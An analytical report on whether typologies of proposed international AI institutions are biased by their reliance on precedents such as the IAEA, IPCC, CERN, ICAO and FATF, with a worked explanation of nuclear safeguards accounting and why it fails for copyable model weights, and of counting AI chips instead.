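# Precedent bias in typologies of international AI institutions

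## The typologies and the charge against them

Researchers, executives and politicians have proposed new international institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) over the past decade, and much more often since 2023. Some of these institutions would set safety standards, while others would inspect data centres, pool research money or share the technology with poorer countries. Several groups of scholars have sorted the proposals into types, usually by what each institution would do. Such a classification is called a typology, and the tasks used to sort the proposals, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance, are called functions.

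Typologies help officials compare proposals. For example, a foreign ministry that hears calls for both a nuclear-style inspectorate and a shared AI laboratory can use a typology to see that the two would do different jobs rather than compete. Officials can also use its list of functions to check which ones an existing organisation performs and which are not being performed at all.

Most typologies illustrate each type with a precedent, meaning an existing or past body that an author cites as the model for a proposed one. Five precedents come up again and again:

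- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957, helps countries use nuclear energy and inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations (UN) body from 1988, assesses the published science on climate change for governments.
- The European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) is an intergovernmental laboratory for particle physics, the largest in the world.
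- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for air transport and audits how governments apply them.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing and names the countries that fall short.

Politicians and executives use the same bodies as models. According to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Rishi Sunak wanted something like CERN for AI when he was British prime minister, while Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured something like the IAEA.

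Governments created all five bodies without AI in mind. Typologies may therefore leave things out because the bodies they cite lacked them, a suspicion this report calls precedent bias. This is a hypothesis, and no direct test of it appears to exist. How plausible it is depends first on what the typologies contain.

### Three typologies

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) started from problems and derived eight functions for international institutions. The problems were unequal access to AI, regulations that clash between countries, misuse and accidents that cross borders, and rivalry between states. Four of the functions concern science and technology: conducting or supporting safety research, building consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and distributing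 access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs, which include data, models and compute (the chips and processing time that developers need).

Ho and colleagues then built a grid that rates each function "yes", "no" or "maybe" against four objectives. Monitoring compliance, for example, gets a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk and a "maybe" for ensuring safe development. The grid also records who was already active in 2023. The OECD and the G7, among others, were working on consensus, two international standards organisations had begun work on norms, and several governments were restricting exports of advanced chips. They found little activity on implementation support, oversight or certification.

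The team first used precedents when it grouped the eight functions into four institutional models, combining functions that work well together and that "have precedents in existing organizations". A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, like the IPCC and similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would take on the rule-making functions, with ICAO, the IAEA and FATF as its precedents. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire AI systems and spread access to them. Its precedents are two global health partnerships (Gavi and the Global Fund), the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel, and the Atomic Development Authority, which diplomats proposed after the Second World War but never created. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together, as CERN and the fusion project ITER do.

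The Governance Organization is an example of a model that is only loosely based on its precedents. Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring it could use. States could report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate. The body could check whether governments have adopted good rules, as FATF and ICAO do. There could also be inspections of large data centres, which would partly resemble the IAEA's inspections. Ho and colleagues do not say which of these precedents the new body should copy. They also call their taxonomy "not exhaustive" and do not claim that their grouping is the most promising one.

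Maas and Villalobos (2023), in LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, did something different. LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and the work is a literature review. The two authors collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them under seven models. For each model they listed the existing bodies that other writers commonly cite, 35 in all, and added 24 of their own that they considered promising and underexplored. The models, with some of the common examples, are these:

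- scientific consensus-building (the IPCC);
- political consensus-building and norm-setting (the OECD, the G7, the G20);
- coordination of policy and regulation (the World Trade Organization, ICAO, the IAEA, FATF);
- enforcement of standards or restrictions (above all the IAEA and its safeguards, the measures for checking that nuclear material does not go to weapons);
- stabilisation and emergency response (the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the financial system);
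- international joint research (CERN, ITER, the International Space Station);
- distribution of benefits and access (Gavi, the Global Fund, the IAEA's fuel bank).

Maas and Villalobos found that proposals for enforcement bodies were especially common, and a significant part of the literature refers to some sort of "IAEA for AI". They also found that most proposals were vague about the attributes a new institution would need. They tried to widen the range with 24 additions, including the commission behind the international food code, the secretariat of the treaty on trade in endangered species, and a European air-pollution programme whose treaty regime has proven particularly adaptive.

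Maas and Villalobos first separate five ways of governing AI across borders. States can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad. They can apply existing international law to AI as it stands, or adapt existing institutions. They can create new institutions modeled on past or existing ones. Or they can create entirely new kinds of institution, on the view that the old ones mostly do not provide adequate models. The difference between copying and inventing matters a great deal for precedent bias. Maas and Villalobos say that they focus mainly on copying and cover invention "to a lesser extent". Their example of invention is "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators to compete to oversee AI companies. The review contains mostly familiar bodies partly because Maas and Villalobos chose this scope, which they state openly.

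They also name thirteen kinds of institution that they did not cover in detail because AI scholars rarely propose them. These include international courts, military alliances, disaster-relief organisations and producer cartels such as OPEC. The omissions are real. The two authors took their models from the AI literature, so whatever had narrowed that literature also narrowed their review. A shortage of precedents was not the cause, since OPEC and the International Criminal Court are as easy to cite as the IPCC.

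The third typology is from Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). They argue that the search for one global AI institution has faded and that the world will instead get a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. They group the functions in earlier proposals into four: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising regulations, sharing access and benefits, and promoting collective security.

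For each function, they describe the bodies that others have proposed as models, then give at least as much space to the limits of those models. On standards, for instance, they begin with ICAO and its maritime counterpart, object that governments alone run both, and turn to the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers are represented alongside governments. They then present FATF as a small group whose rules spread to the rest of the world. On security, they start with the IAEA, then cover export-control groups, military confidence-building measures, early-warning systems for financial crises and epidemics, and even cooperation on asteroid defence.

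The table shows where each of the five bodies fits. The comparison comes from reading the three texts side by side and does not appear in any of them.

| Body | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Klein and Patrick |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization; Frontier AI Collaborative (fuel bank) | Coordination; enforcement; benefits and access (fuel bank); emergency response (as an underexplored example) | Collective security; access and benefits |
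| IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Scientific understanding |
| CERN | AI Safety Project | International joint research | No function of its own; appears under scientific understanding and under access and benefits |
| ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination | Standards and harmonisation |
| FATF | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination | Standards and harmonisation |

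The three typologies each put the IPCC, ICAO and FATF in a single category, and roughly the same one each time. Only the IAEA appears in several, because it does several jobs. But the typologies are not independent. Maas and Villalobos reviewed the proposals of Ho and colleagues, and Klein and Patrick drew on both when they consolidated their functions. Later authors may have found the earlier sorting sensible, or they may have inherited it without much thought, and we cannot tell which from the table.

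### Typologies since then

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) takes the opposite order from Ho and colleagues, starting with existing institutions. Microsoft invited experts on ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC, FATF and the main international financial regulators to a workshop, commissioned case studies, and then distilled four functions from what these institutions do: monitoring and managing severe risks, setting and implementing standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. Microsoft did check that each function also answers a need that exists for AI, but a task that none of these institutions performs had little chance of getting onto the list. This typology is the most exposed of those here to the charge of precedent bias. It also arrives at nearly the same four functions as Klein and Patrick.

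Work from 2025 and 2026 has not obviously replaced these typologies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sorts proposals differently, by legal form, separating binding treaties from voluntary "soft law", but it still gives the familiar example of the IAEA as a relevant existing institution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names two of its four institutions after nuclear precedents in its title (the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on the seven models of Maas and Villalobos and develops the IAEA as a model for AI, while *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses both the IAEA and the IPCC as institutional references. These papers show that such bodies are still cited after the burst of proposals in 2023, but four works are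 too few to show how common the practice now is.

### The charge

An institution's design reflects the particular problem governments built it to deal with. The charge is that the favourite precedents share three features that suit their original problems but not AI.

IAEA inspections depend partly on having physical material to count. Uranium and plutonium have to be mined, processed and stored, so inspectors can check a country's declarations against its stock and detect missing material. The core of an AI system is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can copy them. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts the stock will not detect a theft.

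The IPCC model also depends on a subject that changes slowly. Each round of IPCC assessments takes six to seven years, which is workable for climate science. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that AI models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. An assessment of AI on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

The remaining feature is state-only membership, meaning that only governments may be full members and vote. This works well enough where governments own the activity or control it tightly. But private companies build frontier AI, and in such a body a company has no vote and only the duties that its own government chooses to pass on.

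The charge depends on precedents supplying a typology's categories as well as its illustrations. If they only helped readers picture a proposal, none of this would do a typology much harm. But if an author accepts a type of institution only when a known body is an example of it, a task that no such body has performed will not become a type, however badly AI governance needs it. We would then expect typologies to lack a body that traces copies of stolen weights, a procedure for changing a rule within weeks of a new capability, and a body in which AI developers hold votes and owe duties directly. An inherited omission is a gap of this kind, missing from both the typology and the precedent it cites. It would be hard to spot, because a list of seven or eight types looks complete.

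That argument is serious, but these authors did notice that AI is digital, fast and private, so any version that accuses them of missing this is false. Ho and colleagues list a "quickly changing risk landscape" among the key challenges for their Governance Organization, warn that researchers with access to a model might copy its weights, and would allow companies and civil society into several of their institutions. Klein and Patrick cover all three features, objecting that the IPCC's timetable makes little sense for AI, that ICAO has no seats for industry, and that AI, apart from the most advanced chips, spreads far more easily than the materials for a nuclear weapon.

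The remaining charge concerns where these points appear. In all three typologies they mostly appear as limits on a model the author has already described, and hardly ever as a function or model of their own. The clearest case is the role of technology companies, which Klein and Patrick discuss in their conclusion, after the sorting is done. They call it a "recurrent dilemma" across all four of their functions and recommend novel approaches to it.

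Speed and voting rights, though, are conditions under which an institution has to carry out every one of its tasks, so a typology of functions may omit them simply because neither is a function. If so, the complaint is against sorting by function at all and has little to do with precedents. But tracking materials that anyone can copy is a task that a typology could list. Ho and colleagues come close to listing it, because their input-control function covers models and data as well as compute, although the only existing effort they cite for it is export controls on chips.

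Some of the proposals in the typologies also do not fit the supposed pattern. Maas and Villalobos include Chowdhury's proposal for a global body that AI companies would fund and that could make decisions binding on them. Another, by Gutierrez, is for an institution with an arbitration board where private developers could challenge the institution's warnings. Both are listed under models whose leading examples are bodies of states, so using those models did not exclude these ideas, at least as individual entries.

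### Who has made the charge

Many people have made parts of this charge, nearly always about one precedent at a time and most often about the nuclear one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy relies on a well-defined set of techniques and on specific materials that only some parts of the world have. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and gathers the main objections to doing so, though she thinks the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ. Stewart has objected that AI is digital and hard to detect. Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour, and Stewart have pointed to the part that non-state actors play in developing it, and Sepasspour also to its fast and uncertain course. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that AI develops quickly relative to the pace of international diplomacy.

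These critics are arguing about whether AI resembles nuclear technology, not whether a list of possible institutions has gaps. Two remarks in the typologies come closer to the second question. Klein and Patrick complain that people who propose institutional analogies "have seldom interrogated the relevance of these models in any detail". That neglect would explain how a bias could survive, but the complaint does not identify anything the typologies lack. Maas and Villalobos warn that proposals for new institutions, especially those that draw analogies with organisations set up decades ago, often underestimate how much global governance has changed. Their reasons are political. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies, and the United States has moved away from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. Those reasons are compatible with thinking that the IAEA's methods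 would suit AI perfectly.

No work seems to criticize typologies on all three grounds of materials, speed and membership. One may well exist, because the literature is scattered across law journals, think-tank papers and preprints. Klein and Patrick come closest. They raise all three points, but they direct the one about materials at the IAEA, the one about speed at the IPCC, and the one about membership chiefly at ICAO. To establish a bias in typologies, one would also have to show that the precedents share these features and that the typologies omit something because of them.

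## How a precedent could shape a typology, and how one could tell

A precedent can cause an omission only if it affects what an author thinks of. Suppose a researcher wants to propose an international body for dangerous AI systems. She thinks of the IAEA because it is the best-known body that deals with a dangerous technology. The IAEA sets safety standards, inspects sites, supports research and helps countries with peaceful uses, so she writes down an AI version of each task. The list looks complete, so she stops. She never considers whether somebody should trace stolen copies of model weights, because nothing in the IAEA's work would remind her of it.

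In this account, a researcher recalls an international body, transfers its tasks to AI, and stops looking for alternatives. Research on analogies gives good reasons to expect the first two steps. Precedent bias depends on the third, for which the evidence is more mixed.

### Recalling, transferring and stopping

An analogy ordinarily transfers ideas from a known case to a new one. Gentner, in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of*, describes the intuition behind this, that two situations with substantial parallels probably have further ones. The inference is often sound, but it can only carry over what the known case contains.

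Political scientists have studied recall mostly in foreign policy. In a 1976 book, Robert Jervis argued that an event shapes a person's later perceptions more if the person lived through it, if it came early in their career, and if it had large consequences for them or their country. He added that knowing a wide range of other events makes it easier to arrive at alternative views. Yuen Foong Khong similarly wrote of the "repertoire of analogies" that formative events leave to a generation. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, adds that policymakers draw on events that everyone has heard of. The IAEA and CERN are that well known among people who write about technology and diplomacy.

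On stopping, Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* quotes two passages from Jervis's book. One calls analogies a "useful shortcut to rationality" that also obscures how the present differs from the past. In the other, Jervis complains that decision-makers do not examine several analogies before choosing the most helpful one. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* gives an example of an analogy that shortens a list of options. The usual lesson about appeasement leaves a leader with two choices, to appease or to resist, and people who apply it do not consider combining them. Precedent bias would affect a typology in a very similar way.

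Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, proposed that scholars and decision-makers alike tend to err by holding on to an established view for too long. He cited an experiment by Bruner and Postman in which people took longer to recognise playing cards when the suits and colours were reversed, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first. But Jervis also warned against calling every such case a distortion, because nobody can interpret facts without some prior theory, and people who reject contrary evidence often do so consciously and for stated reasons. He observed that Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did.

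Most of this evidence comes from leaders who had to act quickly, whereas Ho and colleagues had time to develop their work. They discussed early versions at seminars in September 2022 and June 2023, and they thank 21 people by name for comments. They also cite about a dozen existing or proposed bodies, so the criticism that people rely on a single analogy does not apply to them. But using a dozen precedents does not prevent bias if all of them lack the same feature.

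In *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended a remedy, which *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarises. For each of several past cases, the decision-maker writes down the similarities to the present, the differences, and what follows from both. An author who did this for the IAEA would have to list as a difference that AI model weights can be copied, and then say what that implies for an AI institution's design. Precedent bias is most likely where an author skips this last step.

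A conclusion drawn from a poor analogy can still be right. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May faulted Harry Truman for drawing false analogies when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, but supported his initial decision to send troops. Similarly, an author could cite an ill-fitting precedent and still produce a complete list of functions.

### How states choose institutions

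The study of institutions also has a theory of why people stop searching. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal assume that states have "bounded rationality", meaning that they see only some of their options and accept the first that is good enough. A state with a new problem therefore starts with whatever institution already deals with such matters. After an outbreak of an unknown virus, for example, it goes to the World Health Organization. If several institutions could take the problem, the state chooses among them. It might take a North American trade dispute to either the regional trade agreement or the World Trade Organization. If no institution fits, states try to change the rules of an existing one. They create a new institution only when that fails too. Doing so is rare and usually follows a crisis such as the Second World War.

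Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) add in the book's second chapter, *International institutional choice*, that states become more willing to take the costly and risky routes as existing arrangements become less suitable. In the *Conclusion*, they report that actors at critical moments often "do not know what they do not know". An author with the same limits would start from a familiar body, adjust it for AI, and invent something new only if the adjusted version plainly failed. She would then leave out a task because she had never thought of it.

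The theory only partly applies to people who write typologies, though. Limits on knowledge affect both states and authors, but in states the expense and risk of change reinforce the tendency to stay with what they have. An author who imagines a new kind of institution faces little of that expense or risk.

The theory also supports a rival explanation. If states rarely create institutions from nothing, an author who wants governments to listen has good reason to model her proposals on existing bodies. She may know what the precedent lacks but judge that governments would not agree to add it.

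Duncan Snidal helped to write this theory of limited search, and ten years later he was one of eleven co-authors on the typology by Ho and colleagues. His presence could have made the team more alert to the pull of existing institutions, or more convinced that a realistic proposal has to stay close to them. The typology doesn't show which, because it leaves out of scope whether the new institutions should be created from scratch or developed from existing organisations. Snidal's book is about that choice.

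### Hatz's defence of the nuclear analogy

Hatz gives the fullest reply to critics of precedents. For her review of the nuclear analogy, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. Her search terms paired "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", and she found further works through reference lists. She included works only if they were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

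She sorted the 43 works by the problem they address:

- How societies first tried to control a powerful new technology, including the secrecy around the atomic bomb and the early plans for international control.
- International security and strategy, such as arms races, deterrence and limits on the spread of key materials.
- International institutions and agreements, where the idea of an "IAEA for AI" belongs.
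- Safety regulation within countries, with lessons from nuclear licensing, accident reporting and liability law.

Her central finding is that authors use the nuclear comparison in three ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. First, they borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Second, they take warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Third, the comparison makes drastic proposals for AI harder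 to dismiss, because governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

This is a good answer to critics who reject the nuclear analogy because AI is different, but a weaker one to precedent bias. Each of the three uses bears on that bias differently.

Borrowing concepts from nuclear history has little bearing on the charge of precedent bias, since a vocabulary for deterrence does not produce a list of institutional tasks. Bold proposals count against the charge more directly. If nuclear history leads authors to consider an international monopoly that they would otherwise have thought absurd, the precedent has lengthened their list, but with something nuclear planners had already proposed. The charge concerns tasks that nobody needed in the nuclear case, and nuclear history cannot make those tasks seem respectable in the same way.

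Warnings are the most interesting case, because authors who draw them have noticed a difference. Hatz reports that several of them, having found software hard to verify, turned to governing advanced chips, which can be located and counted, and compared chips to uranium and plutonium. Sastry and colleagues give independent reasons for this choice, namely that chips are physical objects and few companies supply them. These reasons count against the criticism that such authors went looking for the part of AI that looks most nuclear. Sastry and colleagues also point out that the release of trained model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware, so the analogy did not hide this problem from them. The review was not built to show whether the analogy discouraged anyone from designing an institution to address the problem.

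Hatz included only works that really engage with a nuclear case, which excluded some of the careless uses of the analogy, where one would most expect a precedent to do harm. The 43 works she selected show what careful authors can do with a comparison, but they are weaker evidence of how the average proposal uses one. She also covers only the nuclear field, so the IPCC, ICAO and FATF would need separate treatment.

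### What each explanation predicts

If precedent bias is at work, the gaps in a typology should match the gaps in the bodies it cites. Authors should tend to overlook companies when they model a function on a body that has no companies as members, and to include companies when the body has them. Frequent dropped functions, meaning tasks that the precedent performs but the typology leaves out, would count against the hypothesis, because an author who leaves out half of what the IAEA does is not simply copying it.

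Omissions due to political feasibility should look different. The author has thought of the task but doubts that governments would accept it, so we would expect the text to name the task and give the reason for leaving it out. Some authors keep a function despite such doubts. Ho and colleagues include "monitor compliance" among their eight functions, although they think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult and say that intrusive inspections make consensus harder. Other authors may drop an unrealistic idea without mentioning it, and the text would then look the same as if they had never thought of it.

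The third explanation is the authors' background. If it is correct, the gaps should vary with the authors' discipline or employer, regardless of which bodies they cite. International lawyers might overlook technical tasks, and employees of AI companies might be slow to propose duties that bind those companies directly. The effect of background is hard to separate from precedent bias, because background also affects which precedents come to mind. An arms control specialist thinks of the IAEA sooner than a banking specialist does. The most useful comparisons would be between authors with similar backgrounds who cite different bodies, or between authors with different backgrounds who cite the same one.

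Even a perfect match between precedents and gaps would not prove that the precedents caused the gaps, because an author may choose a precedent that already fits her aims. Mumford gives an example from the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone around him was thinking of the Gulf War, which suggested a quick and spectacular strike. He wanted to prepare Americans for a long war, so he thought of Vietnam instead. He seems to have chosen the analogy to fit his aim. Likewise, a researcher who has already decided that AI needs inspections will cite the IAEA. Her typology and the IAEA may then both lack a role for companies, but the cause would be her original interest in inspecting states, and a different precedent would not have changed her list.

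The order of a published argument is weak evidence of whether precedents shaped a typology. Ho and colleagues present their precedents after their list of functions, which suggests that the list did not come from the precedents, but people do not always write in the order in which they thought. A better test would be to randomly assign different precedents to comparable groups of experts, ask each group which functions an AI institution needs, and compare the lists.

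### Grading what a typology does with a problem

Without such an experiment, one has to compare texts, and saying only that a typology "omits" a problem is too crude. A typology can treat a problem, such as the speed of AI development, in one of the three ways graded below. The grades are for comparing typologies and do not come from the literature.

| Grade | What the text does | What it suggests about precedent bias |
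|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does not mention the problem | The authors may never have considered it, as the hypothesis says, or may have left it out silently |
| Named as a difficulty | Discusses the problem as a challenge or limit, perhaps with suggestions, but gives no function or institution the job of dealing with it | The authors did consider it; the precedent may still have fixed the headings |
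| Given a function | Includes a function or type of institution whose job is to deal with it | Counts against the hypothesis for that problem |

Ho and colleagues' treatment of speed is a clear example of the middle grade. They raise the issue repeatedly. They say their scientific commission would need experts who can keep reinterpreting a changing field, and they concede that looser, less official panels might respond better. They also say that international standard-setting "tends to be a slow process" and may not keep up with AI, so they suggest that their standard-setting body work with faster expert bodies, use expedited procedures, and leave urgent risks to smaller groups of states at first. But none of their eight functions is to revise a standard at short notice or respond to a sudden danger. Their description of the function of setting norms and standards covers establishing them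 but does not mention changing them. A generous reader could say that setting standards implies updating them, and would then give the higher grade.

The middle grade rules out the simplest version of precedent bias, in which Ho and colleagues never thought of speed, but a weaker version remains possible. They treat slowness as a normal property of international standard-setting and look for ways around it. One would expect this from people who had existing bodies in mind, but also from people who had observed those bodies accurately. They do not say that they considered a rapid-response function and rejected it as unrealistic, so the text offers little direct support for the feasibility explanation.

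Maas and Villalobos include an emergency-response model, with the Financial Stability Board as its leading example. Ho and colleagues neither include such a function nor cite the board. This fits the hypothesis that the choice of precedents shaped the typology, but a team with little interest in emergencies would also have had no reason to cite the board. Ho and colleagues do cite ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. If any of these bodies can change its own rules quickly, Ho and colleagues left out a function that one of their precedents had, and the limits of those precedents cannot explain the omission.

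## The IAEA: checking materials that can be counted

Authors who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually have the agency's safeguards in mind. Safeguards depend on keeping records of physical materials, so if the IAEA has led authors to overlook something, it is most likely something that such records can't cover.

### How safeguards work

Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on their nuclear material. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), four of them had not concluded the necessary agreement with the IAEA by May 2023.

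Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how such an agreement works. The country first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check that the buildings match the layout the country described, and keep the sites under surveillance. They also seal containers. If a seal is unbroken at the next visit, nobody has opened the container, and the inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. The IAEA reports that more than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under safeguards, and that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

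The centre of the bookkeeping is the material balance equation. For the period between two stocktakings, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should end the year with 550 kg. If inspectors find only 540 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for.

The IAEA judges how serious a gap is by comparing it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The missing 10 kg in the example is more than one significant quantity, so the inspectors would want an explanation.

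A gap does not prove theft, though. Some material sticks to pipes or leaves the plant in waste, and every instrument has a margin of error. At a large plant, that margin can be bigger than the amount needed for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the yearly balance could be wrong by 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell from the balance alone whether someone had stolen 8 kg. They would have to measure to within 0.1% to reduce the uncertainty to one significant quantity.

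Inspectors can improve the check by calculating the material balance more often. In one month the same plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg, so a sudden theft of 8 kg would be just large enough to detect. A slow theft is harder to catch. If the instruments read 1% too high every month, the errors add up to the same 80 kg by the end of the year. If the errors vary at random, they partly cancel and typically come to about 23 kg (6.7 × √12), still almost three significant quantities. These calculations are simplified, because they ignore errors in measuring the stock that stays in the plant, but they show why inspectors need seals and surveillance as well as counting, even for a physical material.

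The equation also covers only what a country has declared. Baker reports that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although all these weapons programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Iraq came close to building one despite inspections. The agency now also receives tips from national intelligence services, and inspectors can investigate suspicious sites much more easily in countries that have accepted an extra agreement called an Additional Protocol. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there have been few known attempts to cheat the system and a successful one might not be known.

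### Why the equation fails for model weights

Now suppose a company holds one copy of a model's weights, and it neither receives nor sends out any copies during the year. In June an intruder copies the file over the internet. At the end of the year the company still has its one copy, so the inspector's sum is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the books balance even though somebody else now has the model.

Engineers can reduce measurement error in the plutonium plant, but better instruments would not help with model weights, because the count was already exact. The problem is that the equation assumes a thing can only be in one place. An inspector who wanted a true count would have to search every computer that might store a copy.

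Several critics of the nuclear model have made this objection in general terms. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that safeguards like the IAEA's would not suit something intangible. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that by 2025 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that people could run compressed versions on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can monitor them.

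The IAEA has managed without counting bomb designs, even though nuclear weapons depend on them and anyone can copy them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this offers little reassurance about AI. A bomb design is of limited use without plutonium or enriched uranium, and past cases suggest that access to designs is often not enough for a country to build a weapon. Model weights, by contrast, are the finished product of an expensive training process. A moderately skilled person who obtains them can skip that process, since running a model takes much less computing power than training it, and can often remove the model's safety features. The paper cites researchers who did this to Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released openly, with $200 and a single chip.

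The nuclear safeguards system could leave information largely uncounted because controlling the material was enough. A verification system for AI that did the same would miss the model's weights, which matter most once training is over.

### Counting chips instead

The main reply, which the previous section touched on, is to count the specialised chips that developers need to train a frontier model.

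Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. It is quantifiable because it is easy to measure and report. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and some steps in production depend on a single firm. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control because they have both civilian and military uses.

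The material balance equation works well for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends 500 elsewhere, it should have 11,500. If inspectors find 11,450, then 50 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they come in whole numbers and so there is no equivalent of the 1% measurement error at the plutonium plant.

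In another respect, chips are harder to check than uranium, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix comparing the two. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors cannot use the techniques that identify uranium by its emissions. The appendix also notes that a chip is more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. This matters for verification because a chip can be exactly where its owner declared it and still be used to train a forbidden model, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

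Baker considers whether states could agree to such checks. He limits the question to rules on training with very large numbers of specialised chips, and assumes that mechanisms built into the chips would help inspectors verify what the chips had done. He then takes the main obstacles that nuclear negotiators faced and asks whether the AI versions would be worse:

- On secrecy, governments might have to disclose where their data centres are. Nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
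- On cost, Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, if the rules covered only compute-intensive development in data centres.
- On the lack of legal precedent, states could begin with a limited system and extend it, as they did with nuclear inspections.

Baker concludes that preparation could make each obstacle manageable, meaning no worse than one that states overcame in a successful nuclear system. Much depends on developing ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and software, at a price owners will accept. Baker also admits that governments are probably less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, because they give AI security a lower priority.

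### The limits of counting chips

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their approach, the most serious being that the amount of compute worth controlling keeps changing. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with fewer calculations each year, and a dollar buys more calculations as chips improve. Developers may also learn to split training between several smaller data centres, which are harder to identify. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as adding compute continues to improve models. Regulators could then keep track of those models even as older capabilities spread beyond their control.

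Compute therefore has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in fifty years as it is today, but a compute threshold starts to go out of date as soon as regulators set it. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such controls at least once a year. Counting chips avoids the problem that software is intangible, but regulators still have to keep up with rapid technical change.

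A small model can also be dangerous if it is specialised. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ calculations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A 2023 American executive order tried to allow for this by requiring developers to report most models only above 10²⁶ calculations, but setting the limit a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute could not reliably cover the hardware needed for such small models, and that other policies would have to deal with them.

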